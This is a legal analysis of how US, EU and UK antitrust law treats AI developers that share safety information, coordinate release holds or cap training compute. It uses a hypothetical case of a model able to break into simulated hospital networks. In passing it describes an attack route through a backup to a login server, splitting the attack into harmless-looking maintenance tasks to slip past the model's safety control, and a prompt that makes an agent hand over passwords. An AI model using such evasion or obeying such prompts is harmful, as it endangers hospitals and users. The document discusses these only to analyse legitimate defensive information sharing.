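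Courts have accepted some arguments about market failure. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), dentists had restricted one another's advertising of discounts and quality. The Supreme Court thought the restrictions might help patients, who can't easily check a dentist's claims, and it ordered a fuller analysis. Buyers of AI can't easily check a claim that a model is safe, so this reasoning supports common tests and published results. It gives much less support to a delay meant to protect people who aren't buyers, and no Supreme Court decision has allowed competitors to limit output for that reason.

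Lawrence's claim that preventing a catastrophe increases output avoids this difficulty, because output is an ordinary concern of antitrust law. Suppose, using invented figures, that a joint one-month delay costs customers $1 billion worth of AI services, and that a disaster would lead to a shutdown costing them $100 billion worth. If the delay lowers the chance of disaster from 5% to 3%, it saves $2 billion on average, twice what it costs. If it lowers the chance only to 4.5%, it saves $500 million on average, which is less than it costs, so output falls overall.

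Lawrence's arithmetic is sound, but nobody can reliably tell a judge whether a month's delay would lower the risk by two points or half a point. The argument also counts only lost AI services. An attack that closed a hundred hospitals might not reduce AI sales at all, so the calculation would leave out the people with the most at stake. The argument is therefore most useful for a delay with a narrow, measurable purpose, such as fixing a flaw that would force every developer to withdraw its model.

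Developers may also rely on *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), in which college athletes challenged limits on what universities could give them. The Supreme Court judged the limits under the rule of reason because college sport requires some agreement among competitors. It also wrote that businesses need not use anything like the least restrictive means of achieving a legitimate purpose. By that reasoning, a 14-day delay for repairs would not become illegal merely because a judge thought 12 days might have been enough.

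In *NCAA v. Alston*, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the college athletes who had challenged the National Collegiate Athletic Association's rules. The association had asked for lenient treatment partly because it pursued social goals as well as commercial ones. The Court refused and, citing *Professional Engineers*, told it to take any request for special treatment to Congress. *Alston* gives developers some freedom in how they carry out a lawful joint project, but it does not let them justify a slowdown by its benefits to society.

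Antitrust law gives developers more room to cooperate on standards. One expert consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce suggested that a standard-setting organisation could address safety concerns under existing law. Another warned that industry groups have a long history of using safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Both views are consistent with the case law. A standard is easier to defend if it sets the safety result a model must achieve, applies equally to every developer, and its drafters don't know whose model will fail. A standard that sets a launch date has little to do with how safe a model is.

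### What government involvement changes

The law gives developers strong protection from antitrust liability when they ask for legislation or obey it, but almost none when an official merely encourages them. Developers often assume that government support is enough to protect them.

Competitors' right to lobby the government together comes from *Noerr*, a 1961 Supreme Court case. Railroads had run a publicity campaign against the trucking industry and persuaded Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill that would have let trucks carry heavier loads. The Court held that the Sherman Act did not apply, even if the railroads wanted to destroy their competitors, because people must be free to tell the government what they want. A, B and C may therefore jointly ask Congress to slow down the whole industry, including its smaller firms.

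*FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) shows the limits of this protection. Lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C. jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. They argued that they had been petitioning the government and that higher fees would get their clients a better defence, but the Supreme Court held the boycott illegal per se. Developers that agreed to release nothing until Congress passed an AI safety law would be in a similar position, although they would not be demanding money.

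When a federal law requires a delay, developers can follow it without making any agreement with each other. Felstead considers the cleanest solution to be a law that orders developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, but thinks such a law is unlikely in the near term. The protection from antitrust liability covers only what the law requires. If Congress ordered a 14-day hold and the developers agreed among themselves to extend it to 30 days, the extra 16 days would come from their own agreement and would not be protected.

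State laws can also displace competition, but under stricter conditions. The state must have a clear policy of doing so, and if it leaves decisions to private parties, its officials must actively supervise them. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), a state board run mostly by practising dentists told other businesses to stop whitening teeth. The Supreme Court refused the board immunity because the state had not supervised it. A state AI commission would face the same problem if developers' employees sat on it and decided when competitors could release models.

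Informal encouragement from officials was no defence in *Socony-Vacuum*, the 1940 oil case. Large oil companies had bought surplus petrol from small refiners to keep its price up. They argued that federal officials had known about the plan and encouraged it under a recovery programme. But Congress had set up a formal approval process, and the companies had not used it.

A minister who makes a friendly remark, or an official who invites developers to a White House meeting or asks for voluntary restraint, may be able to discourage the DOJ from suing but cannot stop subscribers or a state attorney general from doing so. An official record of the request could still help developers explain why they all acted at once, since each may have been responding to the government and not to the others. It would not help much if their messages showed that they had also exchanged promises with each other.

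Amodei asked for a waiver, but the executive branch has no general power to waive Section 1 of the Sherman Act, so broad protection from private suits would have to come from Congress. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption, according to Asianet Newsable. Critics such as Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request a ruse. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports doubts among lawmakers and smaller companies.

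### A 30-day hold after one finding

In the running case, A found that its unreleased model, Heron-3, can break into simulated hospital networks. Suppose that on 5 May, the day after the test, A asks B and C to hold all their releases for 30 days so that hospitals can fix the weakness and the developers can test a monitor together.

If B and C accept, they have an agreement to limit output, and whether it is lawful depends mainly on how closely the hold fits the danger. Suppose B runs A's test and finds that its model cannot carry out the attack. B had planned to launch on 15 May, and a 20-day delay at $2 million a day would cost it $40 million. Its customers would meanwhile be waiting for a model that does not have the flaw. C's model can carry out the attack, so C has a reason to delay even without the agreement.

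The dates also look bad for A. The hold would end on 4 June, and A does not intend to launch Heron-3 until 24 June. A would give up nothing while keeping B's new product off the market. A's engineers may be thinking only of the hospitals, but a plaintiff would show a jury the two launch dates side by side.

A should send B and C the test, explain how serious the danger is and report it to the authorities. B and C can then decide separately whether to delay, without telling each other or A what they have decided. The three can still agree on when to publish the details of the attack. Chip and software companies did this in 2017 with two serious chip flaws, Meltdown and Spectre. They kept the flaws secret for months while they prepared fixes and coordinated the announcement, but they continued to sell their products.

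If the developers believe that only a joint hold will protect the hospitals, they should narrow it to models that fail the test, and each developer should be free to launch a model as soon as it passes. The evaluator should decide which models pass, and the hold should end on a fixed date based on how long the hospitals need for repairs. With these terms, the developers could reasonably argue that the hold is a restraint ancillary to a joint repair project. But no court has accepted that argument for an AI model, so their lawyer should not approve even this version without formal legal protection.

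### A yearly cap on training compute

A also requests a cap on the computing power each developer uses for training. Suppose A plans to use 1.5 billion chip-hours next year, B 2 billion and C 1.2 billion, and A proposes a limit of 1 billion each. The limit would cut their combined training by 36%, from 4.7 billion chip-hours to 3 billion, and save them $3.4 billion at $2 per chip-hour.

A court would probably hold this cap illegal per se. The cap does not address a particular flaw, is not needed for any joint project and would recur every year. It would also prevent B from training on more computing power than A, which now has the largest market share. The savings strengthen the case against the cap, because companies often form cartels to spend less on improving their products without facing new competition.

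The cap might not make AI safer. The September essay concedes that developers may get around limits on inputs, according to The New Indian Express. If B found a training method that needed half the computing power, it could double its progress without exceeding the cap. To check compliance, the developers would also have to show one another their training compute, which is among the riskiest information they could share. They might then ask the cloud provider to refuse chips to anyone over the limit, which would add a boycott to the agreement.

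Developer A may cap the computing power it uses for training and publish its reasons. It may also join developers B and C in asking Congress to set a limit for every developer. Until Congress acts, each of them must decide alone how much computing power to use.

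## How EU and UK law differ

Developers A, B and C also sell their models in Europe, so a lawyer who has cleared their exchange under Section 1 must ask most of the same questions again under EU and UK law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition and may affect trade between member states. The UK's Competition Act 1998 contains a very similar ban. European law requires less evidence of coordination than US law, and it prohibits some exchanges of information without proof that they did harm. But unlike the per se rule, it lets companies defend any restriction on its merits, at least in principle.

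The European Commission, which enforces Article 101 alongside national authorities, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover but cannot send anyone to prison. Customers can sue for their losses in national courts, but EU law does not triple damages. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can impose fines up to the same limit, and individuals can face up to five years in prison for some cartels, including agreements to limit supply.

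### When several companies are one undertaking

Article 101 covers dealings between undertakings. An undertaking is any entity engaged in economic activity, whatever its legal form, so it can consist of several companies. Two companies belong to the same undertaking if one exercises decisive influence over the other, which in practice means determining how the other behaves on the market.

In *Viho Europe BV v Commission of the European Communities* (1996), Parker, a pen maker, had made each of its national subsidiaries sell only in its own territory. Viho, a Dutch wholesaler, complained that this divided up the European market. Parker owned all the subsidiaries' shares. According to Freie Universität Berlin's *Doctrine of the Single Economic Entity*, a team appointed by Parker also controlled their sales targets, margins, costs and stocks, and gave them instructions on prices and discounts.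 The European Court of Justice (ECJ) held that Parker and its subsidiaries were one economic unit, so Article 101 did not apply to their dealings with each other, even if those dealings harmed outsiders. The US Supreme Court had reached much the same result in *Copperweld*.

In the EU, a parent company may have to pay for its subsidiaries' offences. In *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2009), subsidiaries of a Dutch chemicals company had joined a cartel for a vitamin used in animal feed. The ECJ held that the authorities can presume that a parent exercises decisive influence over a subsidiary it wholly owns. The parent escapes liability only if it proves otherwise. Soulier Avocats' *Antitrust infringements attribution of liability within groups of companies* explains that such presumptions help the authorities hold parents liable for their subsidiaries' conduct. The ECJ later applied the same presumption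 to Goldman Sachs, which had sold some of its shares in a cable maker but kept all the voting rights.

Below that level, the facts matter more than the percentage. A minority shareholder can exercise decisive influence if it has unusual rights, such as the power to approve the company's budget and business plan. To determine whether a cloud provider and an AI developer are one undertaking, lawyers therefore have to read the contracts between them.

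Under its 2023 *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (the Horizontal Guidelines), the Commission will generally not apply Article 101 to agreements between parents and a joint venture over which they exercise decisive influence, if the agreements concern a market where the venture is active. Simmons & Simmons' *What's in the new Horizontal BERs and Guidelines?* points out that parents can therefore share sensitive information with the venture about its own business.

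The Commission still applies Article 101 when the parents create the venture, change its scope or make agreements with it about products it doesn't sell. It also applies Article 101 to agreements between the parents that don't involve the venture. Two developers that jointly own a company selling AI-image detectors can discuss the detector's price with that company, but they should not agree on the price without it.

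### How one meeting can be enough

Article 101 prohibits concerted practices as well as agreements. A concerted practice is a looser form of coordination in which companies knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. To prove one, an authority must show contact between competitors, later conduct on the market and a causal link between the two.

*T-Mobile v NMa* (2009) shows how little contact this may take. On 13 June 2001, representatives of all five Dutch mobile operators met and discussed a cut, due around 1 September, in the standard commission they paid dealers for signing up subscribers. Confidential information came up at the meeting. A sixth operator could not build a network because the government had issued no more licences. The Dutch competition authority fined all five companies.

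The operators argued that one meeting was not enough to establish a concerted practice, and Vodafone added that market conditions would have forced the cut anyway. The Dutch court that referred the case also doubted whether talks about dealers' pay could count, because they did not directly concern consumer prices.

The ECJ started from the principle that each company must decide its own policy independently. A company may watch its competitors and adapt, but it may not contact them in a way that replaces normal competition by revealing its intentions. An exchange of information restricts competition by object if it can remove uncertainty about "the timing, extent and details" of a change in a company's conduct. An authority can condemn a restriction by object without proving its effects. The exchange need not directly involve consumer prices, because Article 101 also protects the competitive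 structure of the market.

The ECJ reasoned that the number of meetings competitors need depends on what they are coordinating. A complicated cartel may require regular contact over many years, but one conversation can be enough to coordinate a single change to one term of business. The ECJ also held that courts must presume that companies which take part in such contact and stay in the market use what they have learned, unless they prove otherwise.

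Suppose A's engineer mentions on a safety call that Heron-3 will launch on 24 June, and B's engineer says nothing. Under Section 1, a plaintiff would need more evidence that B had committed itself to anything. Under EU law, the European Commission could presume that B took the date into account when planning its own launch. B could avoid that presumption if its engineer objected clearly enough for everyone on the call to understand, or if B reported the disclosure to an authority. The Commission treats an unread email differently, accepting that sending a message to a competitor's employees does not by itself prove that they knew what it said.

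### Public statements that competitors answer

A public statement can also lead to a concerted practice. In an example from the guidelines, a chief executive tells investors that her industry needs higher prices and that she would follow any increase her competitors announced. The European Commission considers this an invitation to collude. If competitors respond with similar statements, or act in a way that shows they took the invitation into account, they may all have broken the law.

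The Commission therefore advises companies not to announce strategic steps that depend on what their competitors do. A developer that publicly offered to delay its next model if its competitors did the same would go against this advice.

A company that receives such an invitation can reduce its risk by publicly distancing itself from it. Clubic reports that Mark Zuckerberg responded to the call for a slowdown without endorsing it. Whatever his purpose, his response would help Meta in a European investigation.

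### What the Commission treats as sensitive

In the guidelines, the European Commission lists prices, costs, capacity, production, customers and plans to enter a market as potentially sensitive information. It generally excludes non-confidential technical matters, such as standards and health and safety, and scientific data that benefits consumers and reveals nothing about strategy. These exclusions cover most published test methods. A new jailbreak is confidential, so the exclusion for technical matters does not cover it, but it usually reveals little about its sender's future prices or launches.

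One of the Commission's examples resembles AI developers sharing clues about distillation. In it, social media platforms tell one another who is selling counterfeit goods, including names, email addresses and internet addresses. The Commission sees no restriction by object in this and thinks the information is unlikely to be commercially sensitive. It advises the platforms to document the exchange and to share sensitive details only when they are needed to identify the counterfeiter. Developers could rely on this example, although their position is slightly weaker because a company that copies an AI model may compete with them, whereas a counterfeiter does not compete with a social media platform.

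Article 101 also covers exchanges made through an intermediary. If A gives its launch date to an evaluator and can reasonably foresee that B will receive it, A may be liable for accepting that risk. A is not liable if it could not have foreseen how the evaluator would leak the date. The intermediary may be liable too. In *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015), the ECJ upheld fines on a Swiss consultancy that had organised meetings for cartels of chemical makers, even though it sold no chemicals.

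The European Commission and the CMA are both now looking at exchanges through shared software and data services. In February 2026, the CMA opened an investigation into suspected information sharing among large hotel chains through one data provider, according to Mayer Brown. A month later, the acting head of the Commission's competition department confirmed a large-scale effort on pricing algorithms and said the Commission could pursue such cases without showing a formal agreement.

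The Commission also worries about companies left out of an information exchange. In 2022 it closed a case about an Irish database of insurance claims, whose users held 98% of the market, after the insurers' association promised others fairer access. Developers that share information on attacks should likewise let smaller competitors join on published terms.

### An exchange that is unlawful by itself

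The sharpest difference from US law appears in a Portuguese banking case. From 2002 to 2013, 14 banks exchanged detailed monthly information about home loans, consumer credit and business lending. The six largest managed 83% of the country's banking assets. Portugal's competition authority fined the 14 banks a total of €225 million without claiming that they had agreed on interest rates or divided up customers.

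The banks argued that the authority should at least have examined the effects of the exchange, but the ECJ disagreed in July 2024. Its press release on the case, *The exchange of information over a period of more than ten years* (2024), explains that a market works normally only if companies remain uncertain about what their competitors will do. An exchange that removes this uncertainty can therefore be a restriction by object, even if it isn't part of a wider cartel.

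For that to happen, the information must be both confidential and strategic. Information is confidential if companies in the market do not already know it. It is strategic if, alone or combined with known facts, it may reveal a competitor's plans on something they compete over. The banks had told one another how they intended to change their credit spreads, the margin between what a bank pays for funds and what it charges borrowers. Even last month's lending volumes could count, because a bank might combine them with other figures to work out its competitors' intentions.

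The ECJ left the final assessment of the facts to the Portuguese court. Its formal ruling, quoted by Wingerter (2024) in *Autonomer Informationsaustausch als bezweckte Wettbewerbsbeschränkung*, is limited to a detailed monthly exchange in concentrated markets that are hard to enter. Frontier AI fits that description of the markets well. The German law firm Noerr, in *Growing antitrust risk of information exchanges* (2025), complains that the judgment leaves companies with more uncertainty and therefore more risk. A Lisbon appeals court later held that the time limit for punishing the banks had passed, but this did not change the ECJ's interpretation of Article 101.

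The part about combining facts matters most to safety teams. Suppose A has announced that it finished training a model on 1 May, and one of its engineers says in a confidential call that A's safety tests always take seven weeks. Neither statement contains a launch date, but B can combine them to predict a launch around 19 June.

### The carmakers who agreed not to do better

BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, held talks about a system that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust by spraying in a liquid called AdBlue. A car with a bigger tank can use more AdBlue between refills and clean its exhaust more thoroughly. The companies coordinated their tank sizes and the distances their cars could travel between refills, and exchanged figures on average AdBlue consumption. According to the law firm Ashurst, the Commission concluded that they had agreed for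 over five years not to compete on cleaning exhaust better than EU law required.

The Commission fined the carmakers a total of €875,189,000. Volkswagen's share was close to €500 million and BMW's close to €375 million (DW, *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities*, 2021). Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. This was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on a restriction of technical development (DieselNet, *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for colluding on urea-SCR technology*, 2021). Partly because the case was new in this way, the Commission reduced the fines by 20% (see also Kramer Levin, *Car emissions case first sanction of an anti competitive agreement*). AI developers would be unlikely to get the same reduction for novelty.

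On the day of the decision, the Commission's competition department sent a letter saying it saw no reason to investigate eight other kinds of cooperation between the carmakers (*Case AT.40178*, 2021). The letter is the department's view and not a formal decision, but it explains which kinds of cooperation concerned the department and which did not. The last column of the table gives possible equivalents in AI.

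| What the carmakers did together | Why the department did not object | Comparable step for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Developed software to control the dose of AdBlue | Each company set it up separately for its own cars | Build a testing program that each developer sets up for its own models |
| Focused joint work on one type of cleaning system | Each could still develop and sell other types | Study one type of misuse monitor but remain free to build others |
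| Standardised the opening of the tank | Drivers could use any bottle or pump, with no apparent loss of cleaning | Use one format for incident reports |
| Wrote joint specifications for parts | These set minimum quality, and each company could demand more | Set a minimum safety level that anyone may exceed |
| Discussed where drivers would buy AdBlue | They needed a supply network, and could share demand data only in anonymous, combined form | Combine misuse statistics through an independent body |
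| Prepared a common position on future laws | They used it only to influence legislation | Ask the EU for common safety rules |

Developers can therefore agree on a minimum level of safety much more easily than on a maximum. If A, B and C agree that every model must block at least 90% of misuse attempts, their agreement resembles the joint specifications for car parts. If they agree that none will block more than 90%, they repeat the carmakers' offence. They would also face legal trouble if they set a minimum and then told one another that they all planned to stop there, since none would then need to fear a safer competitor.

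A pacing agreement differs from the carmakers' cartel because it aims to make products safer, not to avoid the cost of doing so. But Article 101 expressly names agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", and good intentions rarely make them lawful. In 2008 the ECJ held that a plan by Irish beef processors to cut their industry's capacity by about 25% restricted competition by object. It did so even though the industry had too many plants and a study commissioned with the government's help had recommended closures. An agreed cap on training compute would be a similar limit on capacity.

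EU law permits some rules that restrict competition if they serve the public interest. In *Wouters* (2002), the ECJ let the Dutch bar ban lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants, because the ban protected the proper practice of law. In *European Superleague* (2023), the court limited this reasoning to rules that do not restrict competition by object. Developers might therefore use *Wouters* to defend a code of conduct on testing, but probably not an agreement to delay.

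### The four conditions of Article 101(3)

An agreement that restricts competition is still lawful if it meets all four conditions of Article 101(3):

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
- Every restriction in it is indispensable to that benefit.
- It does not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

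The companies have to prove this themselves. In theory they can do so even for a restriction by object, although the European Commission considers a cartel very unlikely to pass.

The narrow version of the 30-day hold would apply only to models that fail the hospital test. The developers could show a benefit, because their models would be safer. Competition would also continue, since they could immediately launch any model that passed and the hold would not bind smaller firms.

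Developers would find the other two conditions harder to meet. The Commission looks mainly at benefits to consumers in the market concerned, here the buyers of AI models, and many of the patients at risk are not buyers. In its chapter on sustainability agreements, it accepts benefits to a wider group if that group overlaps substantially with the buyers. Developers could argue by analogy that hospitals both buy AI models and need protection from them. They would also have to prove that the hold was indispensable, which it would not be if a warning and three separate decisions would protect the hospitals just as well.

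The EU also exempts some joint research automatically, but competitors normally qualify only if their combined market share is no more than 25%, and A, B and C together have 85%.

### Asking Brussels or London first

Since 2004, companies in the EU have had to judge for themselves whether an agreement meets these conditions, but they can ask the Commission for an informal guidance letter if their case raises a new question. Under its 2022 notice, the Commission may decline the request, and it won't answer hypothetical questions. It publishes any letter it issues. The letter doesn't bind national courts, but the Commission will normally not fine a company that relied on it in good faith. In July 2025 it issued letters to port operators that wanted to buy electric equipment together and to carmakers that wanted to negotiate patent licences jointly.

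An exchange of AI safety information would be a good candidate because it raises new questions and the public has an interest in the answers. The developers would have to describe the exchange fully, and private parties could still sue them.

The CMA offers an easier route, but only for environmental agreements. Under the open-door policy in its Green Agreements Guidance of October 2023, companies can bring it a draft agreement and discuss the risks. It will not fine them for an agreement they discussed with it if the CMA raised no concerns or they resolved the concerns it raised, provided they did not withhold relevant information. One of the first applicants was the Fairtrade Foundation, which wanted supermarkets to make longer-term commitments to buy Fairtrade goods.

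Under its guidance on climate change agreements, the CMA counts the benefits to all UK consumers, including those who don't buy the product. That approach would suit AI safety, but developers cannot rely on the guidance because AI safety is not an environmental aim. They would have to persuade the CMA to treat them similarly.

UK courts also have more freedom than before to depart from EU case law. They must generally stay consistent with EU judgments from before 2021, such as *T-Mobile*, but need only take later ones into account, so they could decline to follow the ruling on the Portuguese banks.

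### The running case in Brussels

The Commission would probably agree that the cloud provider and developer B are separate undertakings, because a 25% stake with ordinary rights does not give decisive influence. If the provider could also approve B's budget and business plan, the Commission might treat them as one undertaking. The provider could then discuss the exchange with B, but it might be liable if B broke the law.

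Sending B and C the original report on Heron-3, with its launch date, would be much riskier under EU law than under US law. A US court would probably weigh the report's effects under the rule of reason, while the Commission could treat even a single email as a restriction by object. The edited version would probably be lawful because it described only the attack and the defence, but before A sends it, A's lawyer should check what B could work out by combining it with A's public statements.

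The Commission would probably treat a joint 30-day hold on all releases as a restriction by object too. Unlike defendants under the per se rule, the developers could argue that the hold meets the four conditions for exemption. The yearly cap on training compute would almost certainly fail those conditions, starting with indispensability.

An exemption from Congress would not protect the developers from antitrust law in Europe. The ECJ dealt with this problem in *Wood Pulp* (1988), where producers from outside the European Community had allegedly coordinated their prices to customers inside it. Some of the American producers belonged to an export association that a US statute exempted from US antitrust law. The ECJ held that European law applied because the producers had carried out their pricing in Europe, wherever they had agreed on it. It saw no conflict with the US statute because the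 statute allowed the association but did not require it. The ECJ later annulled most of the Commission's findings for lack of proof, but the 1988 judgment's reasoning on the exemption still stands.

If Congress permitted developers A, B and C to delay their models together, the European Commission could still fine all three, because European customers would wait just as long as American ones. The developers would have a better defence if US law required the delay, because they could then no longer comply with both US and EU law by releasing on time. The Commission accepts compulsion by national law as a defence, but companies that merely follow a European government's encouragement remain subject to Article 101.

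## Getting legal comfort under existing law

A lawyer for A, B and C may conclude that exchanging edited threat reports is lawful but still want more than her own opinion. US law offers several kinds of reassurance, which Miller says give "different degrees of protection and oversight". An agency can issue guidance explaining how it reads the law and may add a safe harbour, but neither stops a subscriber from suing. Only Congress can create an exemption, which takes conduct outside the antitrust laws for everyone.

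A company would normally start with protection it can use without asking anyone, then describe its own plans to an agency. It would turn last to procedures that require formal filings or the President's approval.

### Guidance the agencies have published

The most relevant guidance is the joint statement on cybersecurity that the DOJ and the FTC issued in April 2014. The agencies reasoned that information about cyber threats is usually technical, such as a malicious program's digital signature or an attacker's internet address, and reveals little about prices, costs or output. They said they would judge exchanges of such information under the rule of reason, and that properly designed exchanges were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

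A company can rely on the statement immediately, without filing anything. The statement does not bind private plaintiffs, state attorneys general or judges, though according to Mondaq some courts will probably find agency guidance persuasive. Stanley Woodward, the DOJ's antitrust head, alluded to the statement when he discussed AI safety in September 2026, so the DOJ still seems to stand by it.

The statement covers only part of what safety teams want to share. A report on how thieves broke into a developer's servers is the kind of information the agencies meant it to cover. A prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a poison is also technical, but it threatens people rather than a computer network, so a lawyer could apply the statement only by analogy. Mondaq adds that the statement does not necessarily settle questions about the pace of development, models' capabilities or the timing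 of releases.

The agencies' broader guidelines on collaboration among competitors, issued in 2000, contained two safety zones. Under the general zone, the agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration if its participants together held no more than 20% of each market it affected. A, B and C together hold 85%, and A alone holds 40%. C, with 15%, could have used the zone only by working with smaller developers that together held no more than 5%.

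The zone for joint research might have helped the group more, because it counted research efforts instead of sales. It applied if at least three independent research efforts outside the collaboration had the means and incentive to do closely similar research. If three of the smaller firms in the running case had enough chips and skilled staff to study misuse monitors, A, B and C could probably have studied them together inside the zone, whatever their own market shares. Neither zone protected agreements that were illegal per se, such as a cap on training compute.

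The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. They said the document relied on outdated methods and failed to address technologies such as AI and pricing algorithms, according to American Action Forum. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, called the withdrawal a decision "made entirely out of spite and resentment", aicentral reports. On 23 February 2026, the FTC and the DOJ asked the public what new guidance should contain and accepted comments until May.

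By mid-November 2026 the agencies did not appear to have issued a replacement or any guidance specific to AI, although the DOJ was reportedly considering some. Most of the antitrust experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted that month opposed an exemption, and many of them wanted guidance. One reasoned that agencies can amend guidance more easily than Congress can amend a law, which is useful when the technology changes quickly. But companies that rely on guidance risk losing it, since a single announcement by the agencies ended safety zones that had lasted 24 years.

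### The 2015 cybersecurity exemption

The *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* gives stronger protection. Under the act, private companies do not violate the antitrust laws when they exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for a cybersecurity purpose, or help one another prevent, investigate or limit an attack. The exemption applies to lawsuits by private plaintiffs as well as by the DOJ and the FTC. Companies do not have to apply for it or notify anyone, but before sharing an indicator they must remove personal information that they know is not directly related to the threat.

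The definition of a threat indicator is broad and includes security weaknesses, ways of exploiting them and methods of defeating a security control. But the threat must be to an information system or the data in it. If A discovers a prompt that makes an AI agent hand over its user's passwords, A can probably send it to B and C under the exemption. The prompt about making a poison is probably not covered.

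Distillation is harder to classify. A copier who uses stolen passwords to reach a model clearly attacks an information system, but one who opens ordinary paid accounts and asks millions of questions may only be breaking the developer's terms of service. The act excludes conduct that solely violates a consumer's terms of service or licence, so developers would have to argue that a large commercial copying campaign goes beyond such a violation. No court appears to have decided whether it does.

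The act's exemption explicitly excludes price fixing, dividing markets, boycotts and the exchange of prices, costs, customer lists or plans for future competition. A, B and C could therefore share the technical traces of an attacker's accounts, but could not use the exemption to defend an agreement to close those accounts.

Part of A's edited report on Heron-3 probably qualifies. The route from an old backup to the hospital's login server describes a security weakness and a way to exploit it. Splitting the attack into routine maintenance tasks may also qualify, as a method of defeating a control that stops the model from attacking computers. The launch date in the original report does not qualify, because it reveals future competitive plans.

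The exemption's main weakness is that it keeps expiring. It was due to end on 30 September 2025, and it lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown and again early in 2026. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) explains that the renewal signed in February applied retroactively. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that Congress extended the act again in September in a temporary funding law. The act was in force on 23 November but due to expire on 11 December, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

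A longer renewal is possible but uncertain. The House of Representatives voted to extend the act through 2035 as part of the annual defence bill. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the Senate failed to open debate on the bill in July, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the bill's prospects after the November elections uncertain. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the act, has held up a long-term renewal because he wants it to address free speech.

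A lapse would not make sharing illegal, but companies would lose the exemption for new exchanges and have to assess their antitrust risk case by case, as Mondaq's *Expiration Of Critical Cyber Information Sharing Law Creates Confusion* advised after the first expiry. The act would still protect exchanges made before it expired. Congress made one renewal retroactive, but a careful lawyer would not count on another. The developers should put the expiry date in their agreement and decide beforehand which reports they would still send if the act lapsed. The 2014 statement has no expiry date and would remain a reasonable basis for sharing the most technical reports.

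Industry associations told House leaders in July that the administration considered the Treasury's Gold Eagle clearinghouse fundamentally at risk without the act's protections, according to Federal News Network. Companies and agencies use the clearinghouse to find and repair software flaws that AI systems could exploit.

### A meeting with the Justice Department, or a letter

If the published guidance and the exemption leave doubts, the developers can talk to the DOJ. Woodward has promised any frontier lab a meeting. His predecessor, Omeed Assefi, said in April that he was open to "creative solutions" but that his staff were monitoring collaboration in AI, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

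A meeting can take place quickly, and the developers choose what to disclose. They can also learn which parts of the exchange worry the officials before describing it in a public document. But friendly remarks at a meeting do not bind the DOJ or anyone else, and the officials who make them may leave. Gail Slater, Assefi's predecessor, ran the division for less than a year, and Assefi had been replaced by September. The developers should prepare for the meeting as carefully as for a formal request, since they would be telling a prosecutor about an arrangement among competitors.

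A business review letter gives firmer reassurance. A company describes its plan to the DOJ in writing, supplies the relevant documents and answers the department's questions. The DOJ then states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan, or declines to give an opinion. It reviews only proposed conduct, so the developers would have to ask before starting the part of the exchange they were worried about.

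The letter does not bind private plaintiffs or the states, and the DOJ can change its mind. But the department says it has never brought a criminal case over conduct it had cleared after full disclosure. It publishes the request and its reply, and normally releases the supporting documents later unless the company gives a good reason to keep them confidential. A, B and C would therefore have to explain their exchange without revealing an unreleased model or an attack that criminals could copy.

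Two earlier letters concerned proposals similar to the running case. In October 2014 the DOJ cleared TruSTAR, a platform on which companies would report cyberattacks anonymously and compare remedies. CyberPoint, the security firm behind it, had proposed rules to keep prices, costs and output out of the reports. In 2000 the DOJ cleared an exchange of security information run by the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for the power industry. Its members had agreed to discuss only security, and the exchange would not recommend particular suppliers' products.

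A, B and C could copy those precautions, but their request would be harder to approve, because there are only three of them and they also want to share test results. According to Lawfare, antitrust uncertainty is also greater when collaboration requires access to unreleased models. The DOJ might clear the threat reports but decline to comment on the test results, which would at least show the developers where the department saw a problem.

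The FTC offers a similar service, called an advisory opinion. The Commission itself gives one when a request raises a substantial new question or a matter of significant public interest. An exchange of AI safety data probably meets both tests. The Commission can withdraw its opinion, but it will not proceed against a company that disclosed all the relevant facts, relied on the opinion in good faith and stopped promptly when told to. FTC staff can answer other requests, but their opinions do not bind the Commission. Like a business review, an advisory opinion covers only planned conduct and becomes public.

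The DOJ may be more receptive to developers. The Indian Express reports that Ferguson has said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. But he was giving a personal opinion about exemptions, and developers who request a review of an exchange of attack methods are asking for neither an exemption nor a new regulation.

Both procedures often take months, which is too slow when collaboration is urgent, according to Just Security. The agencies can work faster. In March 2020 they promised to answer requests related to COVID-19 within seven days of receiving the necessary information, but they have made no such promise for AI.

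The developers can partly avoid the delay by asking the DOJ about a procedure instead of an incident. If the DOJ has already cleared the categories of information, the evaluator's editing rules and the list of recipients, A can send an urgent report the same day. A would need a new letter only to share something outside those terms.

### Notifying a research venture or standards body

Congress has also reduced the legal risk of joint research. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 covered joint research and development, and a 1993 amendment added joint production. The law gives qualifying ventures two kinds of protection.

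Courts must judge these ventures under the rule of reason, including in state antitrust cases. A venture gets this protection without filing anything. If its members notify the DOJ and the FTC, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual loss instead of three times that amount. This limit applies to damages claims by private plaintiffs and state attorneys general, but it does not prevent lawsuits seeking a court order to end the project.

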